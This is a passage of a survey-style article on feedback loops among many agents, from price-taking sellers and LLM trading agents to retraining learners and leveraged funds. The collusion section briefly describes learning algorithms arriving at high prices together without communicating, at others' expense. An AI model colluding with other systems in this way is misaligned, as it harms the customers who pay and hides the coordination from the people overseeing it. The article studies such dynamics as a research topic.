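# Feedback loops when many agents' joint actions change the environment they optimise against

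## How agents that take their surroundings as fixed can change them together

A feedback loop among many agents arises when their combined actions change the conditions they all depend on, and those changes affect what they do next. An agent is anything that chooses actions towards a goal, such as a household, a bank, a pricing program, or an LLM agent, which is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses and carries out actions. The agents' environment is the set of conditions they depend on, which may include a share price, a server's capacity, the data from which models learn, or a website owner's willingness to answer automated requests for free. Economists have studied these loops mainly in financial markets, where crashes are costly and trades leave a record. More recently, AI researchers have asked how programs that learn and act affect one another outside the laboratory.

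Many methods of choosing an action treat the environment as fixed. The agent acts as if neither its own action nor similar actions by others affected the conditions it depends on. In a market, economists call such an agent a price taker. Someone selling a hundred shares in a large company can rely on the current price, because the sale will hardly move it. But if ten thousand holders reason this way and sell on the same morning, their combined sales lower the price, and each gets less than expected despite being right about the effect of a single sale.

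Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that much of the design of AI systems also treats an agent's surroundings as fixed. In a Markov decision process, a common formal model of sequential choice, the rules that give the probability of the next state and the reward stay the same when the agent changes its behaviour. In a Markov game, the corresponding model for several agents, the next state and each agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. No single policy is best in such a game, because each agent's best choice depends on the other agents' policies. A program trained under the simpler model and released among other adaptive agents therefore meets conditions unlike its training data, partly because of the release itself.

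### The loop in four steps

1. A signal reaches many agents at about the same time. A share price falls, say.
2. The agents react in similar ways. Their rules tell them to sell.
3. Their combined reaction changes the environment. The sales push the price lower.
4. The agents react again to the changed environment, or a supplier withdraws something they need. Holders sell more; a lender calls in its loans.

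The result of step 4 becomes a new signal, and the cycle repeats. The same cycle can also occur outside finance. If a server slows down and a thousand client programs each resend any request that goes unanswered for five seconds, the extra requests slow the server further, until the operator blocks the clients.

Shin (2005) illustrated the loop with London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge that swayed sideways when crowds first crossed it. People on a moving deck adjust their step to keep their balance. If enough of them adjust at once, they push the deck further, and everyone has to adjust again. Engineers found that this happens above a critical number of pedestrians. Shin compared the bridge to market prices and the pedestrians to banks, which add to a price movement by reacting to it.

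### Loop gain

How far a disturbance grows depends on the loop gain, g: the further change in the environment caused by all agents' reactions to one unit of change. Suppose that each 1% fall in a price makes each of N agents sell enough to lower the price by another 0.01%. Together they lower it by 0.01N per cent, so g = 0.01N. Now let outside news push the price down by a shock s. The first round of selling adds gs, the reaction to that round adds g²s, and so on:

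s + gs + g²s + g³s + … = s/(1 − g)

The sum settles only if g lies between −1 and 1. For a shock of 1% it gives:

| Agents (N) | Loop gain (g) | Final fall | Part due to reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01% | 0.01 points |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2% | 1 point |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10% | 9 points |
| 100 | 1 | does not settle | – |

With 100 agents, each round of selling triggers another of the same size, and the price keeps falling until something outside the formula stops it, such as sellers running out of shares.

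The first row shows that an agent acting alone can ignore its own effect with little error, since it would forecast a fall of 1% and see 1.01%. In a group of 90, the same forecast is too small by a factor of ten, although the agent has made no mistake about what its own order does to the price. Each agent also has more influence in the group than it would alone. If one of the 90 stayed out of the market, the price would fall by about 9.1% instead of 10%, because the other 89 react to that agent's sales as well as to the news.

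Feedback amplifies a change when g is above 0 and damps it when g is below 0. Bargain hunters, for example, damp a fall in price by buying. With g = −0.5, a 1% shock ends as a price change of about 0.67%. But if g is below −1 and the agents react in rounds, each correction is larger than the error it corrects, so the price overshoots and swings ever more widely.

Because the final fall is a multiple of the shock, a small shock can cause a large crash. The Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics holds that there are many triggers but few amplification mechanisms, so attention should go to the mechanisms. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand call the volatility that feedback generates inside the system "endogenous risk", to distinguish it from volatility caused by outside news. In the row for 90 agents, news accounts for one point of the fall and feedback for the other nine.

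This can happen even when every agent acts sensibly. Selling when prices fall is a reasonable precaution for a holder who cannot afford a large loss. VoxEU's *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk* describes the belief that sound institutions make a sound system as vulnerable to the fallacy of composition, because a step that makes one institution safer may weaken others.

One simplification in the formula is that it holds market depth constant. Depth is how much agents can trade before the price moves, and a deeper market has a smaller price impact, which is how far a given trade moves the price. In the worked case, each new agent adds sales but no depth, so g rises with N. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which the price moves by a price-impact parameter times the average order per agent, so doubling a population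 of identical traders leaves g unchanged. A population can therefore grow without becoming less stable if depth grows with it.

### Why agents act alike

The worked case also assumed that every agent sells. If 60 of 100 agents sold on a fall and 40 bought, each with the same effect on the price, their reactions would mostly cancel. g would then be 0.2 rather than 1, and a 1% shock would end at 1.25%. So the number of agents matters less than how closely their reactions align. Correlated action means that agents act the same way at the same time, without communicating, because they share models, data, rules or triggers.

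Among the reasons agents act alike, shared models concern AI researchers most. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out that only well-resourced developers can afford to train the largest models, so a few similar models may underlie many agents that look different from outside. The models' training data overlap too. Wang and Saxena (2026) say in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* that builders of trading agents copy a few published designs that share models and news feeds. Rules can also make agents act alike, with no AI involved. Shin observed that mark-to-market accounting, which values assets at current prices, puts every price change on every bank's balance sheet immediately, so the banks adjust together. Agents can also act together when they share only a trigger. A thousand automatic sell orders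 set at the same round number will all fire when the price reaches it.

Ross and colleagues worked out what correlation does to a crowd. They split each agent's action into a part that corrects the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average across N agents is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

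Only the left-hand term shrinks as the population grows. With 100 independent agents (ρ = 0), the variance of the average is a hundredth of one agent's variance. With ρ = 0.5, it is slightly more than half, and adding another million agents would barely reduce it.

Ross and colleagues tested whether LLMs behave this way by giving seven of them the same 64 trading scenarios and comparing the remainders for all 21 pairs. The correlation rose with the pair's average score for general ability. Sharing a provider made no significant difference, so buying models from different companies may diversify less than hoped. Averaging more models could not bring the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. Seven models is a small sample and each appears in six of the pairs, so the link with ability is less certain than the finding that the remainders are correlated.

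Correlation can also vary with the task. In the simulated prediction markets of *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten LLM agents bet on the answers to questions. They were right together on easy questions and wrong together on hard ones, so their errors were concentrated where an independent opinion would have been most useful. Ten such agents are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones. Researchers express this loss as the effective number of agents, which is the number of independent agents whose average would vary as much as the average of the actual, correlated agents.

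Whether acting alike does harm depends on the sign of the common reaction. When the LLM traders of Ross and colleagues received an accurate signal of an asset's value, their agreement brought the price to that value faster. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about the size of the one in 2010, with no attacker present, and found that 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. Taking 9.2% as the shock, g is about 0.47, though this is a rough figure because the simulated market may not respond linearly.

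### What withdrawal adds

So far only the agents have reacted. Suppliers can also react by withdrawing a resource that agents rely on, such as credit, orders to trade against, access or capacity. Withdrawal can change g. In the earlier example, selling by 50 agents turned a 1% shock into a 2% fall. Suppose that price impact is inversely proportional to depth. If alarmed buyers cancel two fifths of their standing orders and the sellers behave as before, each sale moves the price 1.67 times as far, g rises from 0.5 to 0.83, and the total fall is 6%. If the buyers cancel half, g reaches 1 and the price does not settle.

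Withdrawal also tends to be abrupt. An agent can still trade on worse terms when a price moves against it, but it can't borrow at all on a credit line that the lender has closed. Withdrawal that protects the supplier may also ruin the agents. An operator who blocks a thousand client programs damps the server's load, but cuts off clients that sent one request a day along with those that sent thousands. Trivedi and colleagues make a related point about institutions. People who come to see an arrangement as illegitimate resist it, get round it or withdraw from it, and the coordination it provided breaks down. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) includes "agent exit risks" among the hazards it adds to those in Hammond and colleagues' report.

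### Collusion, self-influence and other unstable dynamics

From outside, collusion can look much like the selling loop above. Hammond and colleagues describe collusion in general as secretive cooperation between parties at someone else's expense, such as firms keeping prices high together. Colluders profit, whereas in the loop every seller gets a worse price because the others are selling too, and none of them needs to have considered the others. An observer cannot tell the two apart from correlated behaviour alone, since a common cause can produce it as readily as an agreement can. Learning algorithms make the distinction harder still, because they may arrive at high prices without communicating, and it is hard to ascribe any intention to a simple one.

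A single system can also change its own environment. An election forecast, for example, may affect who votes and so change the result it was meant to predict. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. The owner of one forecasting system can try to measure its influence and allow for it. When there are many agents, each owner may correctly find that their own agent's influence is negligible, even though the combined influence is large and nobody is responsible for it.

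Hammond and colleagues treat feedback loops as one of several "destabilising dynamics". Economists often look for the equilibrium where a group of agents will settle because nobody gains by moving. Hammond and colleagues ask how the group moves and whether it settles at all. When agents learn, their strategies also change. Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that stores an estimated value for each action and updates it from the rewards received, will under modest conditions find the best policy for an agent on its own, but several Q-learners whose interests partly conflict can keep adjusting to one another in cycles indefinitely. Other systems are chaotic, meaning that tiny differences at the start lead to widely different paths, or change abruptly when some quantity passes a threshold, much as the worked case does at the hundredth agent. Hammond and colleagues add that speed makes loops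 harder to stop, because automated traders act faster than their human overseers, and give the 2010 Flash Crash in US shares as an example. They also concede that research had mostly covered small, abstract games with simple learners, and that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in the frontier systems of early 2025.

Manheim had earlier classified failures that arise when several parties each optimise a measure of success. The most relevant class here is accidental steering, in which agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. For example, fishing fleets in separate regions may each monitor the local catch while their total catch passes the point at which the whole stock collapses. This can happen even when the agents share a goal, because none of them can see the total. Darius and colleagues note that Manheim's scenarios are abstract and that he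 did not evaluate their effects on whole systems.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A mathematical proof establishes what follows from its assumptions, including exact thresholds such as g = 1, but not whether any real population meets those assumptions. Economic models add motives and budgets, which explains why a lender would withdraw, but a rival model may reproduce the same crisis. Experiments with people or AI agents give the best evidence of cause because researchers can change one condition and watch the result. However, their groups are small, their stakes are low, and the experimenter has usually built the shared resource into the design. In an agent-based simulation, a computer model that specifies each agent's rule and computes what the population does, researchers can rerun the same crash with and without a given kind of trader. The result is only as good as the rules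 and the price-impact formula. Reconstructions of real crashes involve real money and real withdrawal, but each covers a single history that nobody can rerun. Records from deployed systems cover more cases but are easy to misread. Angrist (2013), in *The Perils of Peer Effects*, warns that individual outcomes go together with group averages whether or not members influence one another, so moving in step is weak evidence of a loop. Where people do influence each other, it is also a mistake to infer individual behaviour from totals. Glaeser, Sacerdote and Scheinkman (2002), in *The Social Multiplier*, point out that the total response includes everyone's reactions to everyone else, which can make each person look far more sensitive than they are.

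## The mathematics of many learners retraining on data they have jointly changed

A learning system reacts to its surroundings by retraining, which means that its owner collects recent data, fits a new model and deploys it. In performative prediction, the model's output affects the next batch of data, so retraining can sustain a feedback loop. Mathematicians have worked out when such a loop settles, first for one learner and later for several that influence the same data.

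### One learner

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its standard form. Deploying a model with parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts, leads to data with distribution D(θ). The function D is called the distribution map. For example, when a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make a default more likely. D(θ) therefore contains more defaults when the model rates applicants as riskier.

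A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a data point z. Retraining chooses the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model brought about:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over z from D(θₜ)

This rule treats the environment as fixed, because it varies θ inside the loss but leaves the data at D(θₜ).

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it returns the same model, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on that data. It is performatively optimal if its loss on that data is at least as low as the loss any other model would have on the data that would result if that other model were deployed instead.

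Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. Under squared-error loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

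Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2, and consider the cases where X = +1. If forecasts had no effect, heads would come up 70% of the time. The stable model forecasts 75%, and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. Its mean squared error is still slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188), because the exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided, and a lopsided coin is easier to predict. An owner who minimises loss, including the effect of forecasts on outcomes, therefore gains from steering outcomes as well as from forecasting them.

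Retraining is sure to reach a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If the parameters move by a distance d, the data distribution moves by at most εd. The measure here is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
- β is the smoothness of the loss. It caps how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the parameters change.
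- γ is the curvature of the loss. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ everywhere, so that it has one well-defined minimum.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. Strong curvature in the loss speeds convergence because a change in the data moves the minimum only a little.

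Perdomo and colleagues also proved that none of the three requirements can be dropped. For each one, they constructed a case in which retraining never settles because that requirement fails. If the loss is linear in θ, and so has no curvature, the model can jump between 1 and −1 forever, however weak its effect on the data. Retraining can also fail to settle when the data respond abruptly to the model. Suppose every outcome is 0 when θ is at least ½ and 1 when θ is below it. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0, and no stable model exists.

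Stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data, so they are close when the feedback is weak. Finding the optimum directly may still be hard, because the loss that includes a model's effect on the data can be non-convex even when ℓ is convex.

### Many learners

*Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) studies learners whose data depend on every learner's model. For example, when several navigation apps forecast travel times, drivers choose routes after looking at one app or another, and all the apps then record the resulting traffic.

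At a performatively stable equilibrium, every learner's model is the best one for the data that all of them have jointly brought about, if that learner takes the data as given. At a Nash equilibrium, every learner also allows for its own effect on the data, and still has no reason to change. In the letters used above, with εᵢ and βᵢ for the sensitivity and smoothness of learner i's problem, the result for stable equilibria depends on

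ρ = √[(ε₁β₁/γ)² + (ε₂β₂/γ)² + … + (εₙβₙ/γ)²]

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable equilibrium, and each round of joint retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most ρ. If ρ is 1 or above, a stable equilibrium may not exist. Every learner adds a term to the sum, so a population can fail the condition even if each member would meet it alone. Nash equilibria require stricter conditions, which Narang and colleagues describe as quite restrictive.

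A small case shows what the condition means. N learners each predict the mean of some quantity, and the mean responds to the sum of their predictions:

mean = a + b(θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N)

Here a is what the mean would be if everyone predicted zero, and b is the effect of one unit of one learner's prediction. Each learner retrains by adopting the mean it last observed. After one round they all hold the same prediction θ, and from then on

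θ′ = a + gθ, with g = bN

The number g is the loop gain. The stable prediction is a/(1 − g), and each round multiplies the current prediction's distance from it by g. Narang and colleagues' condition gives the same boundary. The sensitivity of each learner's data is |b|√N, β and γ are both 1, and adding up N equal terms gives ρ = |b|N.

The sign of b depends on how people respond to the forecast. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish self-fulfilling from self-negating forecasts, with hospital examples of both. A forecast that a patient will probably die may lead doctors to stop life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. A forecast that a patient will soon be readmitted may lead to follow-up care that prevents the readmission. In the worked case, b is positive for self-fulfilling forecasts, such as house-price forecasts that attract buyers, and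 negative for self-negating ones, such as delay forecasts that keep drivers off the affected road.

With a = 1 and every learner starting at zero, retraining gives:

| Learners (N) | b | g | Stable prediction | Predictions in rounds 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.05 | +0.5 | 2 | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.88, 1.94 |
| 10 | −0.05 | −0.5 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 |
| 30 | +0.05 | +1.5 | −2 | 0, 1, 2.5, 4.75, 8.13, 13.19 |
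| 30 | −0.05 | −1.5 | 0.4 | 0, 1, −0.5, 1.75, −1.63, 3.44 |

Whether the feedback is positive or negative, predictions settle with ten learners but never with thirty, even though each learner uses the same method and has no more influence in the larger group. With thirty learners, positive feedback moves the predictions further and further in one direction, while negative feedback makes them overshoot by more each time the learners retrain.

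Retraining can still diverge when each learner allows for its own influence. Suppose each of the thirty picks the prediction that will turn out right once its own effect is included, while taking the other 29 predictions as given. Each round then multiplies the error by b(N − 1)/(1 − b), which is 1.53 for b = 0.05 and −1.38 for b = −0.05, so the error grows in both cases. Each learner has corrected only for the one-thirtieth of the feedback that it causes, and the divergence comes from the rest.

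### Slower learning

Retraining from scratch on the latest data is an extreme choice. A more cautious learner moves only part of the way from its current prediction to the newly observed mean. Let the step size η be the fraction of the gap that it closes:

θ′ = θ + η(a + gθ − θ)

Subtracting the stable prediction a/(1 − g) from both sides shows that each round multiplies the error by

1 − η(1 − g)

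The error shrinks if this factor lies between −1 and 1. At g = −1.5 the factor is 1 − 2.5η, so any η between 0 and 0.8 restores convergence, and η = 0.4 removes the error in a single round. At g = +1.5 the factor is 1 + 0.5η, which is above 1 for every positive η, so the error grows.

Slower learning therefore stops oscillation but not runaway growth. Oscillation comes from correcting too far, so smaller corrections fix it. In runaway growth, each correction moves the prediction further from the stable one, so smaller corrections only delay the result. That delay may still give an owner time to notice the problem and switch the system off. With η = 0.1, the error takes about 14 rounds to double, whereas under full retraining it more than doubles in two rounds.

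The safe step size also shrinks as the population grows. With b = −0.05 it must stay below 2/(1 + 0.05N), which is 0.8 for 30 learners, 0.33 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000. A learner can't work out this limit from its own records, because it depends on how many other learners there are. One careful learner doesn't help much either. If one of 30 learners stops updating altogether, the other 29 still multiply their error by −1.45 each round. A population does better if a random third of the learners retrain at a time, since the average prediction then moves, in expectation, as if everyone had used η = ⅓.

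Narang and colleagues' ρ cannot show any of this, because squaring each term discards the direction of the feedback. When ρ is above 1, slower updates may or may not stabilise the population.

### Cycles and chaos

In the table, the swings at g = −1.5 grow without limit, but real predictions are usually bounded (a share of traffic cannot exceed 100%). *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) shows what happens when learners of a particular kind overshoot within such bounds.

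The agents all predict the same outcome from the same features, as hedge funds might predict a price from economic data. Each agent's model is a set of non-negative weights on the features that add up to 1. The outcome follows its own weights on the features, minus the sum of the agents' weights, each multiplied by that agent's influence λ, which for a hedge fund could be its capital. Because every λ is positive and enters with a minus sign, the agents push the outcome away from their predictions, so the feedback is always damping. In each round, an agent uses the gradient of its squared error to multiply down the weights that made the error worse, then rescales all its weights to add up to 1. Its learning rate η sets how strongly it reacts to the gradient.

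Provided no feature is redundant, this system has exactly one stable point, which also minimises the agents' total loss. Whether they reach it depends on how fast they learn compared with how much they influence the outcome:

- For any fixed set of influences, some learning rate is slow enough. If every agent learns more slowly than that, and their rates differ by no more than a fixed ratio, they converge from any starting point at which all weights are positive. The proof also needs two technical conditions on the equilibria.
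- For any fixed learning rate, some total influence L (the sum of all the λ's) is too much. With two features and a common rate, and with features that are not too strongly correlated, the system is chaotic once L passes a threshold.

Piliouras and Yu's simulation, in which the stable weight on one feature is 0.7, agrees with the step-size formula. Close to the stable point, each round multiplies an error by 1 − 4.2η(1 + L), which is the earlier factor with g = −L and a step of 4.2η. At a learning rate of η = 0.05, the point should therefore be stable for L below about 8.5. If each agent had an influence of 0.5, 17 agents would settle and 18 would not. In the simulation, L = 14 at that rate produced an irregular path that never settled, and the path stayed irregular when the agents estimated their gradients from samples instead of knowing them exactly.

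Chaos here is meant in the sense defined by the mathematicians Li and Yorke. The system has cycles of every length. It also has an uncountable set of starting points such that the paths from any two of them repeatedly come arbitrarily close together and separate again. This set can be a negligible fraction of all starting points, so the theorem proves that chaotic paths exist, but not that most populations would follow one. In the proof, every agent also starts with the same model, which makes the population as correlated as possible.

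Piliouras and Yu adapted their proof from an earlier result about commuters. Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The route to chaos in routing games*, studied a large population that chooses between two roads every day. The cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. After each day the commuters shift towards the road that was cheaper, by an amount that depends on their learning rate η and on the difference in cost. Let N be total demand and p the share who use the first road at equilibrium, where both roads cost the same. The equilibrium becomes unstable when

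N × ln(1/(1 − η)) > 2/(p(1 − p))

For small η the left-hand side is close to ηN, so halving the learning rate roughly doubles the highest safe level of demand. No learning rate is safe at every level of demand. Lowering the rate over time does not help if the number of commuters grows fast enough to offset it.

Behaviour above the threshold depends on p. If the roads are identical (p = ½), the population falls into a two-day cycle. At high demand, nearly everyone takes one road one day and the other road the next. If the roads differ, rising demand eventually brings chaos. In an example with p = 0.7, Chotibut and colleagues found a two-day cycle, then a four-day cycle, and then chaos as demand rose. As in the El Farol and minority games, a choice is worth less the more people make it.

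Averages hide all of this. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average share of commuters on each road converges exactly to the equilibrium share, even when the daily shares are chaotic. A planner who checked only monthly counts on two identical roads would see an even split and might conclude that the system had settled. The cost does show up, because it depends on how widely the shares vary:

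average cost ÷ lowest possible cost = 1 + (variance of the share)/(p(1 − p))

When all commuters switch between two identical roads each day, the variance is ¼ and the average cost is twice the minimum. Standard theory predicts no loss, because the equilibrium of this game also has the lowest average cost. Chotibut and colleagues extended the results to more than two roads, costs that rise faster than traffic, commuters who learn at different speeds, and finite populations.

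### The theory in 2026

Recent work has mostly extended the existing convergence results. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026), which connects the theory to the retraining of language models, notes that standard convergence results still require the data's sensitivity to be small compared with the curvature of the loss. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends a stability result from one learner to many with almost the same proof.

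Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, drop the assumption that models are the only thing changing the data. In each period, some of the data comes from an outside source that changes independently of the model, and only the rest responds to the model. Convergence then needs only ε < γ/((1 − q)β), where q is the smallest outside share in any period. In the worked case this replaces g with (1 − q)g, so thirty learners with g = +1.5 would settle if more than a third of their data came from outside their influence. Outside data can therefore stop a runaway, which slower learning can't do. But the stable model now moves whenever the outside data changes, and the bound on the extra loss from retraining grows with the distance it moves. The survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reports that generative models trained on their own output similarly converge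 if material generated by earlier models makes up a small enough share of the new training data.

Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, work out the margin of error when several learners retrain on finite samples. Their formulas include the uncertainty carried over from earlier rounds. The central result assumes that ρ is below 1. Owners can use it to calculate how precisely they have estimated each step of a process that converges, but they need to establish by other means that their own process converges.

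Finding the optimum remains much harder than finding a stable point. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that an owner can check a model for stability by retraining it on the data it brings about. To check for optimality, the owner would have to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would bring about, which means exploring the whole distribution map.

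Real systems violate several assumptions of these theorems, and a supplier's withdrawal violates two of them. The first is that the data respond smoothly to the model. A website owner who tolerates automated visitors up to some number and then blocks them all is closer to the coarse example above, in which outcomes jumped from 1 to 0 and no stable model existed. The second is that the distribution map has no memory. As Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, the environment reacts to each model as though it were the first one deployed. But a site owner who has blocked a crawler may keep blocking it long after its requests slow down, so returning to the old model need not bring back the old data. Researchers have built versions with memory, and the 2023 survey describes one in which users lose trust in a model that predicts inaccurately. Convergence in that version also depends on a limit on sensitivity.

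The loss functions of large neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so the usual proofs that retraining will settle do not cover them, although it may still settle. Sample size is another obstacle, because in Perdomo and colleagues' version for finite data, the number of samples needed in each round grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data.

The hardest problem in applying these formulas is that the learners don't know the values to put in them. Perdomo and colleagues expect that whoever deploys the model won't know the distribution map, and a firm rarely knows how many others are training on the same data or how fast they update. The experiments in these papers don't provide the missing values. Perdomo and colleagues used real credit records but programmed the borrowers' reactions, and Narang and colleagues combined synthetic tests with a partly synthetic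 one based on ride-hailing data. Such tests confirm that the formulas work when the response is known, but whether a given population of lenders, apps or trading programs has a loop gain of 0.5 or 1.5 has to be measured.

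## Economic models of lenders, dealers and investors who withdraw

Lenders, dealers and depositors withdraw because their own money is at risk. A bank that has lent against shares is safe only while the shares are worth more than the loan, so a falling price gives it a reason to lend less just when borrowers need the money most. Economic models include this motive, which the theorems on retraining omit.

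### A fund with borrowed money

A fund with assets of 100, financed by 80 of debt and 20 of its owners' capital, has leverage (assets divided by capital) of 5. If prices fall by 2%, the assets are worth 98 but the debt is still 80, so capital drops to 18 and leverage rises to 5.4. To get back to 5, the fund must reduce its assets to 90, so it sells 8 and uses the money to repay debt. If its lenders now allow leverage of only 4, it can hold only 72 and must sell 26.

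Suppose there are many such funds, and each 1% of their holdings that they sell lowers the price by 0.1%. At a leverage of 5, a 1% fall makes them sell about 4% of their holdings, which lowers the price by another 0.4%. The loop gain is therefore about 0.4, or in general

g = (leverage − 1) × k

where k is the percentage fall in price for each 1% of holdings sold. The 2% shock ends as a fall of 2/(1 − 0.4) = 3.3%. If market depth halves, k doubles to 0.2, g rises to 0.8 and the same shock ends as a fall of 10%.

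A cut in permitted leverage has mixed effects. It lowers g in every later round, from 0.4 to 0.3 at normal depth. But to reach the new limit the funds must first sell about 27% of their holdings, which lowers the price by 2.7%, more than the original news did. So it matters a great deal when lenders set the limit:

| Leverage allowed | Total fall at normal depth | Total fall at half depth |
|---|---|---|
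| 4 throughout | 2.9% | 5% |
| 5 throughout | 3.3% | 10% |
| 5, cut to 4 after the first fall | 5.8% | about 15% |

Of these limits, 4 is the safest if it was in force all along, but the most dangerous if lenders impose it during the fall. The worked case doesn't include a reason for lenders to do that, or for depth to shrink at the same time.

### Risk limits that force selling

Many banks and funds limit their own leverage through value at risk (VaR), the loss that their holdings should exceed only with a small probability, such as 1%, over a set period. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2013) model a market where all of them keep VaR no higher than their capital. This rule limits leverage to 1/VaR, with VaR measured per unit of assets. If VaR is 0.20, leverage can be at most 5. If volatility then rises by a quarter, VaR rises to 0.25, and a firm at the limit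 has to cut its leverage to 4. This is the same cut as in the worked case, but it happens without any decision by a lender.

In their model, financial institutions trade with value investors, who buy more as the price falls. The institutions care only about expected profit, so if they flee from risk, the cause must be the rule and not their nerves. They also forecast volatility correctly. Since their own trades affect volatility, the solution is a level of volatility that leads to the very trades that produce it:

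volatility = σ₀ × w × e^(−w) × Ei(w)

Here σ₀ is the volatility that outside shocks alone would cause, w is the size of the value-investor sector relative to the institutions' capital (so w rises as the institutions lose money), and Ei is the exponential integral function. If σ₀ is 40% a year, as in the paper's illustration, volatility is 28% at w = 1, 59% at w = 3 and 45% at w = 10.

An institution with plenty of capital can buy when prices drop, which damps the fall. After losses, it has to sell when prices drop, so the feedback can switch from damping to amplifying even though its trading rule hasn't changed. Once it has lost nearly everything, it trades too little to affect prices much. Unrelated assets also start to fall together, because the same institutions are selling them.

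Damping volatility in good times lets risk build up. Low volatility permits more leverage, and the extra purchases raise prices and keep volatility low, so institutions have more to sell when the next large shock comes. When Danielsson and colleagues ran the same random shocks with and without the institutions, prices rose higher and then crashed further with them. Most risk forecasts miss this effect because they treat each institution as a price taker. That assumption may be harmless on 99.9% of trading days, but the remaining days are the ones that matter for stability. The forecasts underestimate risk in calm periods and overestimate it in a crisis.

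The model deliberately leaves out every reason to sell except the risk limit, and its parameter values are only roughly realistic. It shows that a common limit is enough to produce booms and crashes, but it doesn't measure how much of any real crash the limit caused. In the model of *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle*, a VaR rule can worsen the damage that business failures do to banks, but in some circumstances it reduces that damage.

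### Falling prices and tighter funding

Market depth depends on dealers, who buy from sellers and hold the assets until other buyers turn up. Dealers also borrow to buy these assets, but a lender will advance only part of an asset's price, and the dealer pays the rest, known as the margin, from its own capital. A margin of 20 on an asset priced at 100 allows leverage of 5.

Brunnermeier and Pedersen (2009), in *Market Liquidity and Funding Liquidity*, describe two loops that can start when dealers lose capital and have to buy less:

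- In the loss spiral, the price falls further below the asset's true value. The assets that dealers already hold lose value as well, so their capital shrinks again.
- In the margin spiral, the larger price movement makes lenders expect more volatility. They raise margins, each dollar of capital then supports fewer purchases, and the price falls further.

They write the effect on the price of losing one dollar of capital as a series, with one term for each trip round the loop:

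1/a + b/a² + b²/a³ + … = (1/a) × 1/(1 − b/a)

The direct effect is 1/a and the loop gain is b/a, where b is the sum of two terms, one for each spiral. The loss spiral's term is the number of shares the dealers held beforehand. The margin spiral's term is the number they hold now, multiplied by the rise in margin for each dollar that the price falls. Because both spirals add to the same gain, their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. For example, a loss spiral with a gain of 0.4 alone enlarges the direct effect by 67%, and a margin spiral with a gain of 0.3 alone enlarges it by 43%. Together they have a gain of 0.7 and enlarge it by 233%.

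Whether margins rise when prices fall depends on what lenders know. A lender that knows an asset is worth 120 and sees it trading at 110 expects the price to recover, so it can safely ask for a smaller margin, which damps the fall. A lender that sees only prices can't tell a forced sale from bad news, so it takes the fall as a sign of volatility and asks for a larger margin. Brunnermeier and Pedersen consider this second case more realistic, since lenders set margins mainly from past price movements.

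In their numerical example, an asset that last traded at 130 is now worth 120. Customers want to sell 30 shares, and the dealers have 900 in cash. At a price of 120, lenders require a margin of about 30 a share, so the dealers can just afford to hold all the shares and the price stays at 120. But a price of about 94 is also stable. After such a steep fall, lenders require a larger margin, so the dealers can afford fewer shares, and the price stays low because they can't buy the rest. If the dealers start with 150 less in cash, the price can no longer stay at 120. So as dealers lose capital, the price may not react until it suddenly collapses.

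A single firm has trouble insuring itself against a margin spiral. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had fixed the margins on many of its loans for weeks ahead, but firms with similar strategies faced higher margins, and in the spiral that followed the fund could no longer finance its positions. There is also some evidence for the margin spiral from the COVID-19 turmoil. Foley, Kwan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Contagious Margin Calls* that margin increases of over 300% during this period drove suppliers of liquidity out of markets around the world.

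The model assumes that dealers can raise new capital only slowly. If they could raise it as soon as prices fell below true value, they would have a strong incentive to do so, and the spiral would stop.

### Runs, in which leaving first pays

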